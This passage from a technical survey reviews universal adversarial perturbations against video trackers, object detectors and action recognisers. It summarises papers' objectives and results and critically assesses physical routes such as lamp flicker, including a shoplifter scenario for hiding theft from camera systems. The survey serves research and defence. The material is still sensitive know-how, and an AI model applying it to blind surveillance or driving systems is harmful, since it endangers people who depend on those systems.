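Jia and colleagues' attack exploits the tracker's error correction by erasing a car's box and putting a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker accepts the shifted box as the car, infers a false velocity and predicts the wrong next position, so the car's real box may no longer match when the attack stops. The false track can last two seconds, while the real car goes untracked for 0.2 seconds. On 20 driving clips, attacking three frames in a row worked nearly every time, whereas only erasing the box for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. Jia and colleagues computed these perturbations separately for each frame. A universal perturbation could hardly do the same, since the false box has to fit the current track of one particular car.

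### Tracking scores

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) counts all errors and divides them by the number of real objects:

$$\text{MOTA}=1-\frac{\sum_t(\text{FN}_t+\text{FP}_t+\text{IDSW}_t)}{\sum_t\text{GT}_t}$$

In frame $t$, $\text{FN}_t$ is the number of missed objects, $\text{FP}_t$ is the number of false boxes, $\text{IDSW}_t$ is the number of objects whose identity number has changed, and $\text{GT}_t$ is the number of objects present. The number of false boxes has no upper limit, so MOTA can fall far below zero.

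The identification F1 score (IDF1) measures whether each object keeps the same number. It pairs every real object with at most one track and counts only the boxes of that track as correct:

$$\text{IDF1}=\frac{2\,\text{IDTP}}{2\,\text{IDTP}+\text{IDFP}+\text{IDFN}}$$

IDTP is the number of correct boxes under this pairing, IDFP is the number of remaining tracker boxes, and IDFN is the number of remaining real boxes. Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) is the square root of the product of a detection score and an association score, computed at several overlap thresholds.

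Suppose a tracker places a perfect box on a car in each of 100 frames but changes the car's ID halfway through. MOTA is 99%, because the ID switch is the only error in 100 boxes. IDF1 is 50%, because it matches the car to only one of the two IDs, which covers half the boxes. HOTA is 71%, the geometric mean of a detection score of 1 and an association score of 0.5.

### Moving the perturbation into the background

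*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) attacks only the detector. It adds the same perturbation to every frame of a clip so that Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outputs masks, detects no objects.

An attacker who wants to alter few pixels usually penalises the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of all absolute changes. In video, Jacob and colleagues found that this produces visible patches on moving objects, with noise that trails behind them and spreads across the street. The $\ell_1$ norm penalises a change equally wherever the pixel lies, so the optimisation presumably concentrates changes where the detector is most sensitive, on and around the objects. Those places shift from frame to frame, and a perturbation shared by all frames has to cover many of them.

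Their alternative is the nuclear norm. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, in each of which every row is a multiple of one fixed row. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. Consider two perturbations of a tiny image:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ and $B$ each change two pixels by 2, so both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 4. $A$ combines two patterns, with singular values 2 and 2, so its nuclear norm is 4. $B$ is a single pattern with singular value $\sqrt8$, so its nuclear norm is about 2.8. The gap grows as more pixels change. Changing 100 pixels by 2 gives a nuclear norm of 200 if no two share a row or column, but only 20 if all lie in one row.

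The penalty therefore favours stripes and grids that run across the image over irregular specks. A walking person has an irregular outline, while walls, kerbs and road surfaces are closer to a few repeated patterns, so the change tends to end up in the background. It doesn't always, because the norm contains no information about where the background is, and a plain rectangle placed on a person would also be a single pattern.

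The full objective is

$$\min_\delta\;-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathcal L\big(f(x_b+\delta),f(x_b)\big)+\sum_{c}\Big(\lambda_1\|\delta^c\|_*+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\delta^c\|_F^2\Big)$$

where $x_b$ is one of the clip's $B$ frames and $\delta^c$ is one colour channel of the perturbation. The loss $\mathcal L$ grows as the masks under attack depart from the clean ones, and it includes a term meant to lower the confidence of the remaining boxes. $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$, the sum of squared changes, limits the overall strength. At each step, the algorithm discards patterns too weak to be worth their penalty. A second version keeps only the strongest pattern in each channel.

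The table compares both versions with two earlier attacks that also restrict the perturbation's structure, adapted here to use one perturbation for all frames. It gives the number of boxes in the attacked video as a percentage of the number in the clean video. PETS2009 shows pedestrians, and CW4C shows a crossroads in Michigan.

| Attack | Boxes, PETS2009 | Nuclear norm, PETS2009 | Boxes, CW4C | Nuclear norm, CW4C |
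|---|---|---|---|---|
| FW-Nucl | 104% | 36.5 | 82% | 39.4 |
| LoRa-PGD, full rank | 63% | 60.3 | 34% | 67.9 |
| Jacob and colleagues' attack | 6% | 41.3 | 19% | 37.9 |
| The same, strongest pattern only | 45% | 17.7 | 42% | 14.3 |

The new attack removes far more boxes than FW-Nucl at a similar nuclear norm. Even a single pattern per channel removes more than half of the boxes. The comparison is not entirely even, because Jacob and colleagues gave FW-Nucl 30 iterations and their full attack 100, and chose their own penalty weights separately for each dataset. Counting boxes can also miss errors, since a false box offsets a missing one in the total.

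The method assumes a fixed camera and optimises the perturbation on the frames of the clip it attacks. The perturbation is therefore universal over time within one scene, which suits surveillance cameras but not cameras on cars. Jacob and colleagues leave tracking to future work, and a tracker could make the attack less effective. CW4C runs at 60 frames per second, so if the remaining 19% of boxes were spread evenly, the detector would still find each object about 11 times a second, enough to maintain an existing track.

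### One perturbation for a vehicle's camera

Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, do include the tracker. They combined the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with four trackers of the kind described above and tested them on seven maps in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their attack floods the detector with false boxes, as the phantom objects in the attack on NMS did. It maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma(c_i)\,\sigma(p_i)}{\sum_i\big[\sigma(b_i^w)\,\sigma(b_i^h)\big]^2}$$

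where $c_i$ and $p_i$ are candidate $i$'s raw confidence and class score, $b_i^w$ and $b_i^h$ are its raw width and height, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The loss rewards many confident, very small boxes.

Wu and colleagues computed the universal perturbation from sample images of one map. For each image, they moved the perturbation a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and they made 100 passes through the images with a budget of 8. For comparison, they also updated a perturbation during the drive, taking one step on each of 300 successive frames. They call this version image-specific, although each frame starts from the perturbation left by the previous one. This version produced few false boxes in the first frames, so the tracker was largely unaffected until the perturbation had built up.

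The version updated during the drive cut HOTA from 53–56% to 15–17% for trackers that used YOLOv3. With YOLOv4, HOTA fell to 25–27%. The worst MOTA was −773%, which means nearly nine errors for every real object. Misses and identity switches together can account for at most one of these, so the tracker must have reported more than seven false boxes per real object.

The universal perturbation also lowered all three scores with both detectors, but generally by less. Wu and colleagues show the size of these drops only in graphs. They computed the perturbation on the map that generalised best to the others. The results therefore probably overstate the attack's effectiveness somewhat, since an attacker who had to choose a map beforehand might do worse.

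Most of the universal perturbation's false boxes were birds with YOLOv3 and chairs with YOLOv4. The loss raises class scores without specifying a class, so the optimisation can favour whichever class is easiest to fake in a tiny box. A driving system that tracks only vehicles discards these boxes before matching, so they never start a track or take the place of a car. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a chosen class to the objective. Shapira and colleagues did this to create phantom cars, but Wu and colleagues have not tested it on trackers.

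Wu and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise tracking. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022) argues, much as Jia and colleagues had, that attacks on detectors do not work on full systems with a tracker. The disagreement comes largely from different goals. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful if the tracker loses one particular vehicle, whereas persistent false boxes can sharply lower MOTA even if the tracker still follows every real car. Poor average scores in the simulator are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that an attack would make a vehicle lose track of the car ahead.

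### Trackers that follow one object

A single-object tracker can follow any object the user marks in the first frame. Many trackers are Siamese networks, which pass two images through the same encoder: a template showing the marked object, and a search region cropped from the current frame around the object's last known position. The tracker compares their features and returns the best-matching box. It also penalises candidate boxes far from the centre of the region, because objects rarely move far between frames.

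Errors can accumulate when a tracker centres each search region on the box from the previous frame. If an attack shifts the box slightly in one frame, the next search region is off-centre, and repeating the shift moves the box further from the object. Once the object lies outside the search region, the tracker can't find it. *Vanish into Thin Air* instead exploited SAM2's memory of earlier frames.

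Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, trained a generator that turns the template into one perturbation for all later search regions of a video. They trained the generator to lower the true object's score and raise the score of a false box some distance from the centre. The tracker SiamRPN++ placed its box's centre within 20 pixels of the object's in 91% of frames without an attack, and in 18% under an attack with a budget of 8. Without the false box, the attack reduced this only to 54%. A false box too far away worked less well, because the tracker's penalty on jumps counteracted it.

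An attacker can also steer the tracker by switching between 12 perturbations, each for a different direction. On the OTB100 benchmark, with a perturbation budget of 16, this kept the tracker's box within 20 pixels of a path parallel to the object's own in 46% of frames.

In *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers* (2022), Nakka and Salzmann use a generator that sees only the template, so its output has to work regardless of what surrounds the object in later frames. They report that the generator produces almost the same pattern for any template, so a single pattern works for all videos. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) had also presented universal perturbations for steering Siamese trackers.

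Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack for Visual Object Tracking*, optimise a universal perturbation directly. They select the videos where the loss is most sensitive to changes in the input, then go through them in random order, updating the perturbation on one frame from each. They repeat this with 50 random orders and keep the perturbation with the highest total loss. Increasing the loss distorts the features of the search region, lowers the scores of all candidates, and shrinks the box while pushing it in a fixed direction.

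The table compares the EUSA attack with the earlier One-shot Attack, which alters the template of one particular video. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the tracker's box is close to the object's centre. The expected average overlap (EAO) combines overlap with the number of times the tracker loses the object. In the VOT2018 test, the tracker gets a new template each time this happens.

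| Tracker | Precision on OTB2015: clean / One-shot / EUSA | EAO on VOT2018: clean / One-shot / EUSA |
|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN | 87.6% / 27.8% / 26.7% | 0.338 / 0.082 / 0.055 |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 90.5% / 35.7% / 32.7% | 0.413 / 0.115 / 0.072 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 86.4% / 35.3% / 25.9% | 0.411 / 0.101 / 0.056 |
| SiamMask | 83.9% / 65.0% / 34.9% | 0.406 / 0.165 / 0.043 |

A single perturbation used for all videos did at least as much damage as perturbations made separately for each video. Liu and colleagues argue that a new template makes the One-shot Attack ineffective, while EUSA still works because it alters every search region. The EAO values support the comparison, but the One-shot Attack still reduced EAO by more than half on every tracker, so "ineffective" is an overstatement.

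The three parts of the loss are much more effective together. On the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++, each part alone left precision at 54% to 59%, any two left it at 50% or more, and all three lowered it to 33%. With only ten frames, one from each of ten videos, the attack still lowered precision by about 35 points. The perturbation budget was 16, twice that of Wu and colleagues.

Transfer depends on the tracker's design. In Nakka and Salzmann's 2020 experiments, perturbations from a generator trained on SiamRPN++ reduced SiamMask's precision from 84% to 21%, but SiamFC's only from 76% to 75%. SiamFC uses a different encoder and has no component that proposes regions. They later reported strong transfer to four other trackers, including DiMP and Ocean online, which learn to recognise the object during the video.

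### Access to the camera signal

All these perturbations cover the whole image or search region, so the attacker needs control over the picture between the lens and the model. Someone with that control could also replay an old recording, but a universal perturbation has the advantage of leaving the live scene recognisable to a person watching. Liu and colleagues also stress its speed, since an attacker can hardly compute new noise for every frame of a live video. Even with a fast attack, the attacker still needs access to the video feed.

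The attacks on Siamese trackers require even more of the attacker, because they add the perturbation to the search region after the tracker has cropped and resized it. The search region moves with the object, but a film on the lens stays fixed in the full frame, so the attacker would have to work inside the tracker's software or follow its crops and continually shift and rescale the pattern. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Single Object Tracking*, criticise an earlier input-specific attack for the same reason.

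Ding and colleagues place a patch on the object itself, so it appears in both the template and the search region and remains after the tracker restarts. The two images produce feature maps of different sizes, so the attack can't compare them position by position. Instead, it builds a table for each image of how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together. The two tables are the same size, and the attack makes them as different as possible. Another loss term makes the predicted box grow or shrink. Ding and colleagues report success against SiamMask and SiamRPN++ in both digital and physical scenes. Each patch is universal only within one category, such as people or cars.

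Attackers can also alter the light before it reaches the sensor. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a printed pattern of dots on the lens that fooled a classifier, rather than a tracker, in tests on a real camera. In *GhostImage* (2020), a projector shone the image of a stop sign into a real camera, and YOLOv3 detected the sign. The method must account for the projected pattern's limited resolution and altered colours, which would also make fine noise hard to project.

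The sensor-level evidence is weaker because none of the following three studies adds full-frame universal noise to a physical camera's signal while a tracker is running. Wu and colleagues' title refers to attacks on image sensors, but they ran their experiments in the simulator and describe no test on a physical camera. In 2022, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström proposed a device that would add the noise between camera and detector, but it targets detection without a tracker. Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, move the attack into the chip that runs the network, where malware could add the noise after any check on the incoming image. They demonstrated this by simulating the chip and its software together.

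## Video classifiers

An action recogniser gives a stretch of video a single label, such as "juggling balls" or "ironing". It takes a fixed number of frames, called a clip, and returns a probability for each action it was trained to recognise. Its output is as simple as an image classifier's, so the difficulties for an attacker come from the input.

C3D, an early and popular video classifier, takes clips of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels. An image network slides small filters across the height and width of a picture. C3D's filters also span three neighbouring frames, so they can respond to movement as well as shapes. I3D, a later network, uses the same principle, and one of the experiments below runs it on clips of 90 frames.

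### Where a clip begins

A live video stream isn't divided into clips, so a real-time video classifier extracts them with a sliding window. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes three settings of this window: its length, its stride (how many frames it advances at a time) and the frame where the first clip starts. A white-box attacker knows the length and stride but can't look up the starting frame, which depends on when the system began reading the video.

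When the stride is shorter than the clip, consecutive clips overlap, so no single alignment of the perturbation is correct for all of them. With 16-frame clips and a stride of 8, the twelfth frame of one clip is the fourth frame of the next, and the same perturbation has to work in both positions.

To measure how much the position matters, Li and colleagues computed input-specific perturbations for C3D on clips that started at 16 different points of the same video. They compared the noise that a given frame received at different positions. The average correlation was only 0.32 to 0.47 when the frame moved by one position, and it fell as low as 0.17 for larger moves. When noise made for one clip was applied to a clip with a different start, its success rate fell as the offset grew, then rose again towards an offset of 15, where the clip almost coincides with the next one.

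### The circular perturbation

Li and colleagues' solution is to play a 16-frame perturbation $p=(p_1,\dots,p_{16})$ in an endless loop and make it work wherever a clip starts. If a clip begins while $p_{14}$ is on, its frames receive

$$p_{14},\,p_{15},\,p_{16},\,p_1,\,p_2,\,\dots,\,p_{13}$$

Any 16 consecutive frames contain each perturbation frame exactly once, in the same circular order. There are therefore only 16 cases to prepare for, whatever the stride. Let $\mathrm{Roll}(p,o)$ be the perturbation shifted by $o$ frames, so that the sequence above is $\mathrm{Roll}(p,3)$. An attacker who knows nothing about the start should treat all 16 shifts as equally likely, and the average over unknown conditions in the general objective becomes an average over shifts:

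$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty\le 10}\;\frac1{16}\sum_{o=0}^{15}\mathbb E_x\Big[-\log\big(1-Q_y(x+\mathrm{Roll}(p,o))\big)\Big]$$

Here $Q_y$ is the probability that the recogniser gives to the correct action $y$. The loss is about 2.3 if $Q_y=0.9$ and about 0.1 if $Q_y=0.1$. A perturbation with a loss of 0.1 when aligned but 2.3 at the other 15 shifts averages about 2.2. Another with a loss of 0.3 at every shift averages 0.3, so minimising the average loss favours the second, although it is slightly worse when aligned.

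Like Poursaeed and colleagues, Li and colleagues train a generator to produce the perturbation. A unit after the generator shifts the perturbation, then adds it to a training clip.

The attacker may also want to hide only one action. In Li and colleagues' example, a shoplifter wants a shop's camera system to miss the theft. Nobody knows in advance when the theft will happen, so the perturbation has to run all the time, and staff would become suspicious if the system mislabelled every customer. The objective therefore gets a second part. With $T$ for the clips of the target action, $S$ for all other clips and $x_o$ for $x+\mathrm{Roll}(p,o)$, the attacker minimises the average over all shifts of

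$$\lambda\sum_{x\in T}-\log\big(1-Q_y(x_o)\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in S}-\log Q_y(x_o)$$

The second sum is the ordinary training loss on clips of the other actions, which is lower when those clips are labeled correctly. The weight $\lambda$ has the same role as $\omega$ in the attack that hides pedestrians. Because the other actions have many more clips than the target action, Li and colleagues also discarded most of them and filled half of every training batch with clips of the target action.

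A simpler version adds the same perturbation frame to every frame of the video, so that $p_1=\dots=p_{16}$. Shifting the perturbation then changes nothing, so the average of 16 terms reduces to a single term.

These perturbations were tested on C3D with two datasets: UCF-101, which contains YouTube videos of 101 activities, and Jester, which contains videos of 27 hand gestures. The "fixed" perturbation in the table was trained with the second part of the objective but not over shifts.

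| Target action | Perturbation | Target clips mislabelled | Other clips still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | Fixed, aligned | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| | Fixed, average over all alignments | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| | Circular, average over all alignments | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| | One repeated frame | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | Fixed, average over all alignments | 52.4% | 82.4% |
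| | Circular, average over all alignments | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| | One repeated frame | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | Fixed, average over all alignments | 57.8% | not stated |
| | Circular, average over all alignments | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| | One repeated frame | 70.9% | 54.8% |

The paper swaps the two values for the circular perturbation on UCF-101 in a later passage, and it uses 57.8% for two different quantities on "shaking hand". These inconsistencies don't affect the main comparison, because the circular perturbation clearly beats the fixed one on average for all three actions.

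On UCF-101, the circular perturbation, which was trained over shifts, did about as well at an unknown alignment as the fixed one did at the right alignment. The selective objective worked on this dataset too. An ordinary universal perturbation also hid 84% of the lipstick clips, but it left only 45% of the other clips correctly classified. C3D's accuracy without an attack was 96%, so even the selective version introduces some errors that an operator might notice.

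The attack was much less selective when hiding "shaking hand", and the classifier mislabelled more than 40% of the other gestures. No other gesture has a similar motion. By contrast, Li and colleagues point out that the attack can move "sliding hand right" clips to a closely related class, "sliding two fingers right", without changing much of the perceived motion.

These rates are for single clips, while a real system smooths its scores over many. Smoothing may help the attacker, since one correctly classified clip can be outweighed in the average by seven misclassified ones. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often the whole system misses an action.

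### Flicker from a lamp

The circular perturbation can change every pixel of every frame differently, so the attacker needs access to the video signal. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, looked for a perturbation that a lamp could produce. They add the same colour offset to all the pixels of a frame and vary it from frame to frame. A 90-frame clip for I3D has about 13.5 million values, but the attacker chooses only 270 offsets, one each for red, green and blue in every frame.

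The objective adds two penalties to the attack loss. "Thickness" is the average squared offset, and "roughness" grows with fast changes and sudden reversals between frames. In an attack on a single video, minimising only roughness made the flicker more than twice as thick. Pony and colleagues still found it less noticeable, because it changed more slowly.

The penalties only have an effect if the attack loss stops demanding more. Pony and colleagues define

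$$\ell_m=y_t-\max_{i\ne t}y_i+m,\qquad \ell=\max\Big(0,\;\min\big(\tfrac{\ell_m^2}{m},\,\ell_m\big)\Big)$$

where $y_t$ is the probability of the original action and $m$ is a margin, for example 0.05. If the original action has a probability of 0.40 and another has 0.42, then $\ell_m=0.03$ and the loss is 0.018. Once the other action leads by 0.05, the loss is zero and the optimisation only makes the flicker fainter. The squared term makes the loss level off gently near that point, since an abrupt switch between success and failure had caused trouble in the optimisation.

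The universal flicker was computed on the validation videos of Kinetics-400, a dataset of clips showing 400 kinds of human action, and tested on 5,000 other videos. Videos that the network misclassified without the flicker were excluded. The table shows the fooling ratio on I3D.

| Largest offset, as a share of the full range | On the 0 to 255 scale | Computed flicker | The same values in random order | Random jumps between the extremes |
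|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 26 | 58.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% |
| 15% | 38 | 78.1% | 29.3% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 51 | 93.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |

The often-quoted 93% fooling rate requires an offset five times the usual budget for images. At roughly the usual budget, the flicker fooled I3D on about a quarter of the videos. Random flicker at the highest setting also fools the model often, so only about half of the 93% comes from the optimisation. The optimisation helps mostly by ordering the values, since shuffling them among frames and colours more than halved their effect.

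Pony and colleagues also trained their flicker over random cyclic shifts, as Li and colleagues had. It fooled I3D on 83.1% of the videos without being synchronised to them. The loss of 10 points is larger than for the circular perturbation on UCF-101, plausibly because flicker has no spatial pattern and depends on timing alone, whereas noise with a spatial pattern can still work if its timing is off.

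Three smaller networks that take 16-frame clips were also tested, all with 18 layers and the same training data. At the 20% setting, flicker computed for the network under attack succeeded in 77% to 90% of cases, and flicker computed for one of the other two succeeded in 56% to 75%. Even between such similar networks, the transferred flicker did only 12 to 17 points better than the best random flicker, so the raw percentages overstate the transfer.

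For the physical test, Pony and colleagues controlled a coloured LED bulb over Wi-Fi while a person performed actions in front of a camera. A lamp can't emit negative light, so they set its normal brightness to about half of the maximum and let the pattern raise and lower it from there. They also calibrated the colours, because the bulb's red, green and blue don't match the camera's. They favoured smooth patterns because the bulb can't change instantly.

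One version of the attack used flicker computed for a scene recorded beforehand and played it in a similar scene, where the person stood elsewhere and wore different clothes. The recogniser's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing". The change was delayed because the recogniser's 90-frame buffer, which holds 3.6 seconds of video at 25 frames per second, first had to fill with flickering frames. The other version used universal flicker and assumed no knowledge of the scene or action.

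The evidence for both versions is a set of example videos without a success rate, so the 83% from digital tests remains untested in a room. Calibration also can't make a lamp fully match the digital model, because a lamp's offset isn't uniform across the picture. It brightens a white shirt much more than a black sofa and hardly affects a window in daylight. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that the universal pattern is visible and suggest using it where nobody is watching, or where people would mistake it for a faulty light.

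### Frames added at the end

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, add a few black frames with a text such as "thanks for watching" to the end of a video and perturb only these frames. In their example, the classifier still labels the video "bench press" when the added frames are unperturbed, but "surfing" when they are perturbed. Viewers are used to such endings and have no original to compare them with. The attacker also needs only to extend the video, which some platforms might allow even if they forbid changes to its existing content.

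The universal version adjusts the noise on the appended frames to raise the total classification loss over many videos. Chen and colleagues compared it with universal noise on the original frames, using six networks and clips that grew from 24 to 28 frames. Each table entry gives the fooling rate first for noise on the original frames, then for noise on the appended frames. HMDB-51 is another dataset of human actions, with 51 classes.

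| Network | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|
| I3D (ResNet) | 95.4% / 98.1% | 93.0% / 97.8% |
| I3D (Inception) | 2.6% / 69.3% | 2.0% / 2.3% |
| CNN+LSTM | 18.1% / 47.1% | 69.6% / 45.7% |
| C3D | 97.9% / 98.1% | 98.0% / 96.9% |
| ResNet3D | 45.2% / 96.6% | 58.6% / 94.1% |
| P3D | 20.7% / 98.4% | 46.9% / 97.4% |

Appending frames helped greatly on ResNet3D and P3D. On C3D and one version of I3D, both methods already worked almost every time. Attacks on the other version of I3D failed completely on HMDB-51. On CNN+LSTM, which passes features from single frames to a recurrent network, appending frames worked better on one dataset and worse on the other.

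Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to using the same dummy frames in every video, which makes different videos push the noise in more similar directions. When the noise is added to the original frames, different videos push it in different directions, and the pushes partly cancel.

The identical content may matter just as much, because the network receives the same altered frames in every video and only their interaction with the preceding frames varies.

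The comparison has weaknesses. The noise on the appended frames was usually stronger per frame than the noise on the original ones. Chen and colleagues report the noise's average size without a clear scale, so readers cannot convert it into a perturbation budget. They also based the number of iterations for the universal attack on the number of test videos, which suggests that they computed the noise on those same videos. The success rates may therefore be lower on new videos.

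In a separate test, they computed perturbations on five of the networks and attacked the sixth. The fooling rate on the network left out ranged from 2% on one I3D network to 78% on CNN+LSTM, compared with 0% to 36% for noise on the original frames.

The attack suits short uploaded videos. A live stream has no end at which to append frames, and in a long recording the appended frames affect only the last window. A defender who knows about the attack can also discard the final frames before classification.

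### Attacks without the target network

A black-box attacker can estimate gradients by querying the recogniser repeatedly. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) reports that this generally takes about 100 times as many queries for a video as for an image, because a video has many more input values. A universal perturbation computed on a surrogate model avoids these queries.

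Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, reduce the number of values drastically. They use Perlin noise, the texture pattern that had also degraded YOLOv3, and extend it from two dimensions to three, with time as the third:

$$N(x,y,t)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{\Lambda}\mathrm{perlin}\Big(\frac{2^\ell x}{\lambda_x},\frac{2^\ell y}{\lambda_y},\frac{2^\ell t}{\lambda_t}\Big),\qquad \text{noise}=\sin\big(2\pi\varphi\,N(x,y,t)\big)$$

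The wavelengths $\lambda_x$, $\lambda_y$ and $\lambda_t$ set how quickly the pattern changes across the picture and over time. Each additional layer $\ell$ adds detail twice as fine, and $\varphi$ sets the spacing of the resulting bands. These five numbers determine the whole perturbation. A very long $\lambda_t$ gives a nearly still pattern, much like Li and colleagues' repeated frame, while a short one makes the pattern flicker. A second version uses Gabor noise, another computer-graphics pattern.

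The attacker chooses the five numbers that control the noise so that it moves the features of a public surrogate network as far as possible from those of the clean video, averaged over shifts in time. Particle swarm optimisation searches for these numbers by trying many settings at once and moving them towards the best found so far. Xie and colleagues target features because the intermediate features of different networks resemble each other more than their final decisions do. Adjusting only five numbers also leaves little room to overfit to the surrogate.

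They report that the noise mostly stays within 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. In tests on three datasets, it had higher success rates than Li and colleagues' circular perturbation. Letting the attacker also query the target raised success only slightly. Generating the noise takes about 0.015 seconds per frame, fast enough for a camera that delivers a frame every 0.04 seconds.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, need neither a video network nor videos. They compute a 32-frame perturbation on an ordinary image classifier. Neighbouring frames of a real video look alike, so an image network produces similar features for them. Kim and colleagues make a perturbation that destroys this similarity. For the $n$-th frame $\delta_n$ of the perturbation and a still image $x$, they minimise

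$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\eta_k),F(x+\delta_n)\big)+\sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}}\mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\delta_n),F(x+\delta_{n+j})\big)$$

where $F$ gives the network's features, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is their cosine similarity, and $\eta_k$ is random noise that keeps the perturbation from fitting the training images too closely. The first sum moves the altered image away from the original. The second treats copies of one picture with different perturbation frames as a video of a frozen scene, and makes each frame look unlike the two before it and the two after it. UAP-SAM2 had a similar aim, but it had to use the same signal in every frame.

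The experiments used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier ResNet-101 and a perturbation budget of 16. The targets were two versions each of three video networks: SlowFast, TPN and NonLocal. The comparison attacks were earlier methods adapted to the universal setting, including two computed on the larger SlowFast network with UCF-101 videos. The averages in the table exclude that network because those two attacks had an unfair advantage on it.

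| Perturbation | Computed on | Average success, Kinetics-400 | Average success, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' attack | Image network, photographs | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| I2V, adapted | Image network, photographs | 66.2% | 32.9% |
| Temporal translation, adapted | Video network, videos | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| Basic iterative attack | Video network, videos | 53.8% | 21.2% |

The image-based perturbation transferred better than those computed on a video network, which seem to have overfitted to that network. The basic attack fooled the SlowFast network it was computed on for 99% of UCF-101 videos, but fooled the larger TPN on only 9%. The source of the images hardly mattered, since using frames from UCF-101 instead of ImageNet photographs changed the average on Kinetics-400 by less than a point.

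The paper doesn't state whether it counts as successes the videos that the networks already mislabelled without an attack, about 28% on Kinetics-400 and 10% on UCF-101. Even if it does, the attack fooled at least 72% of the correctly labelled videos on Kinetics-400 and 50% on UCF-101, so the result is still reasonably strong.

### What the extra frames are worth

A clip offers many more values to alter than a picture, but the experiments suggest that attackers rarely need them.

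| Perturbation | Values the attacker can set | How it copes with an unknown start |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, for C3D | 602,112 | Training over 16 shifts |
| One repeated frame, for C3D | 37,632 | A shift changes nothing |
| Flicker, for I3D | 270 | Training over 90 shifts |
| Three-dimensional Perlin noise | 5 | Training over shifts |

On UCF-101, the repeated frame worked about as well as the circular perturbation, which has 16 times as many values. Kim and colleagues likewise found that two alternating frames worked about as well on UCF-101 as 32 different ones. Li and colleagues suggest that C3D can recognise most of the dataset's activities from appearance alone, since a lipstick or a bowling lane identifies the activity in any single frame. Recognising Jester's gestures requires motion, and on that dataset the varying perturbation hid "shaking hand" 8 percentage points more often than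 the repeated frame did.

Variation over time can still help when the attacker uses it deliberately. With the same amount of computation, Kim and colleagues gained more from making neighbouring frames dissimilar than from adding more random noise to the training images. Their perturbation also kept its success rate when they shifted it by one to eight frames, although they had not trained it with shifts. The objective helps to explain this, because neither of its two parts depends on where a clip starts. The first treats every frame of the perturbation alike, and the second compares each frame only with its neighbours.

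Perturbing only one frame is harder. *Just One Moment* (2020) attacks action recognisers by changing a single vulnerable frame, and reports that a universal version of the attack needs more iterations and a larger perturbation budget than one made for a particular video.

Frame sampling could disrupt an attack more than an unknown start does. If a recogniser reads only every second frame, a 16-frame clip receives either $p_1,p_3,\dots,p_{15}$ twice or the even-numbered frames twice, and the circular perturbation was not trained for either sequence. A perturbation that alternates between two frames would become one repeated frame and lose the contrast between neighbours. Sampling does not affect a perturbation that is the same in every frame. An attacker who knows the sampling rate can include it in the training, but Li and colleagues varied only the starting point.

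Changes in the noise over time can also reveal an attack. Xie and colleagues report that AdvIT, which detects inconsistencies between frames, accurately catches perturbations like those Li and colleagues proposed but misses the smoothly changing noise that Xie and colleagues use. Kim and colleagues' attack makes neighbouring frames as inconsistent as possible, so such a detector should find it easily, though they didn't test one. An attacker may therefore have to choose between noise that transfers well and noise that looks natural over time.

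All the success rates given here come from convolutional networks, in one case combined with a recurrent one, and most of these designs date from before 2020. None comes from a video transformer or a large encoder pretrained on unlabelled video. The rates may not carry over to such models, because patches computed on convolutional networks barely affected the transformer SegFormer in experiments.

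## Speech recognition: noise over the whole utterance

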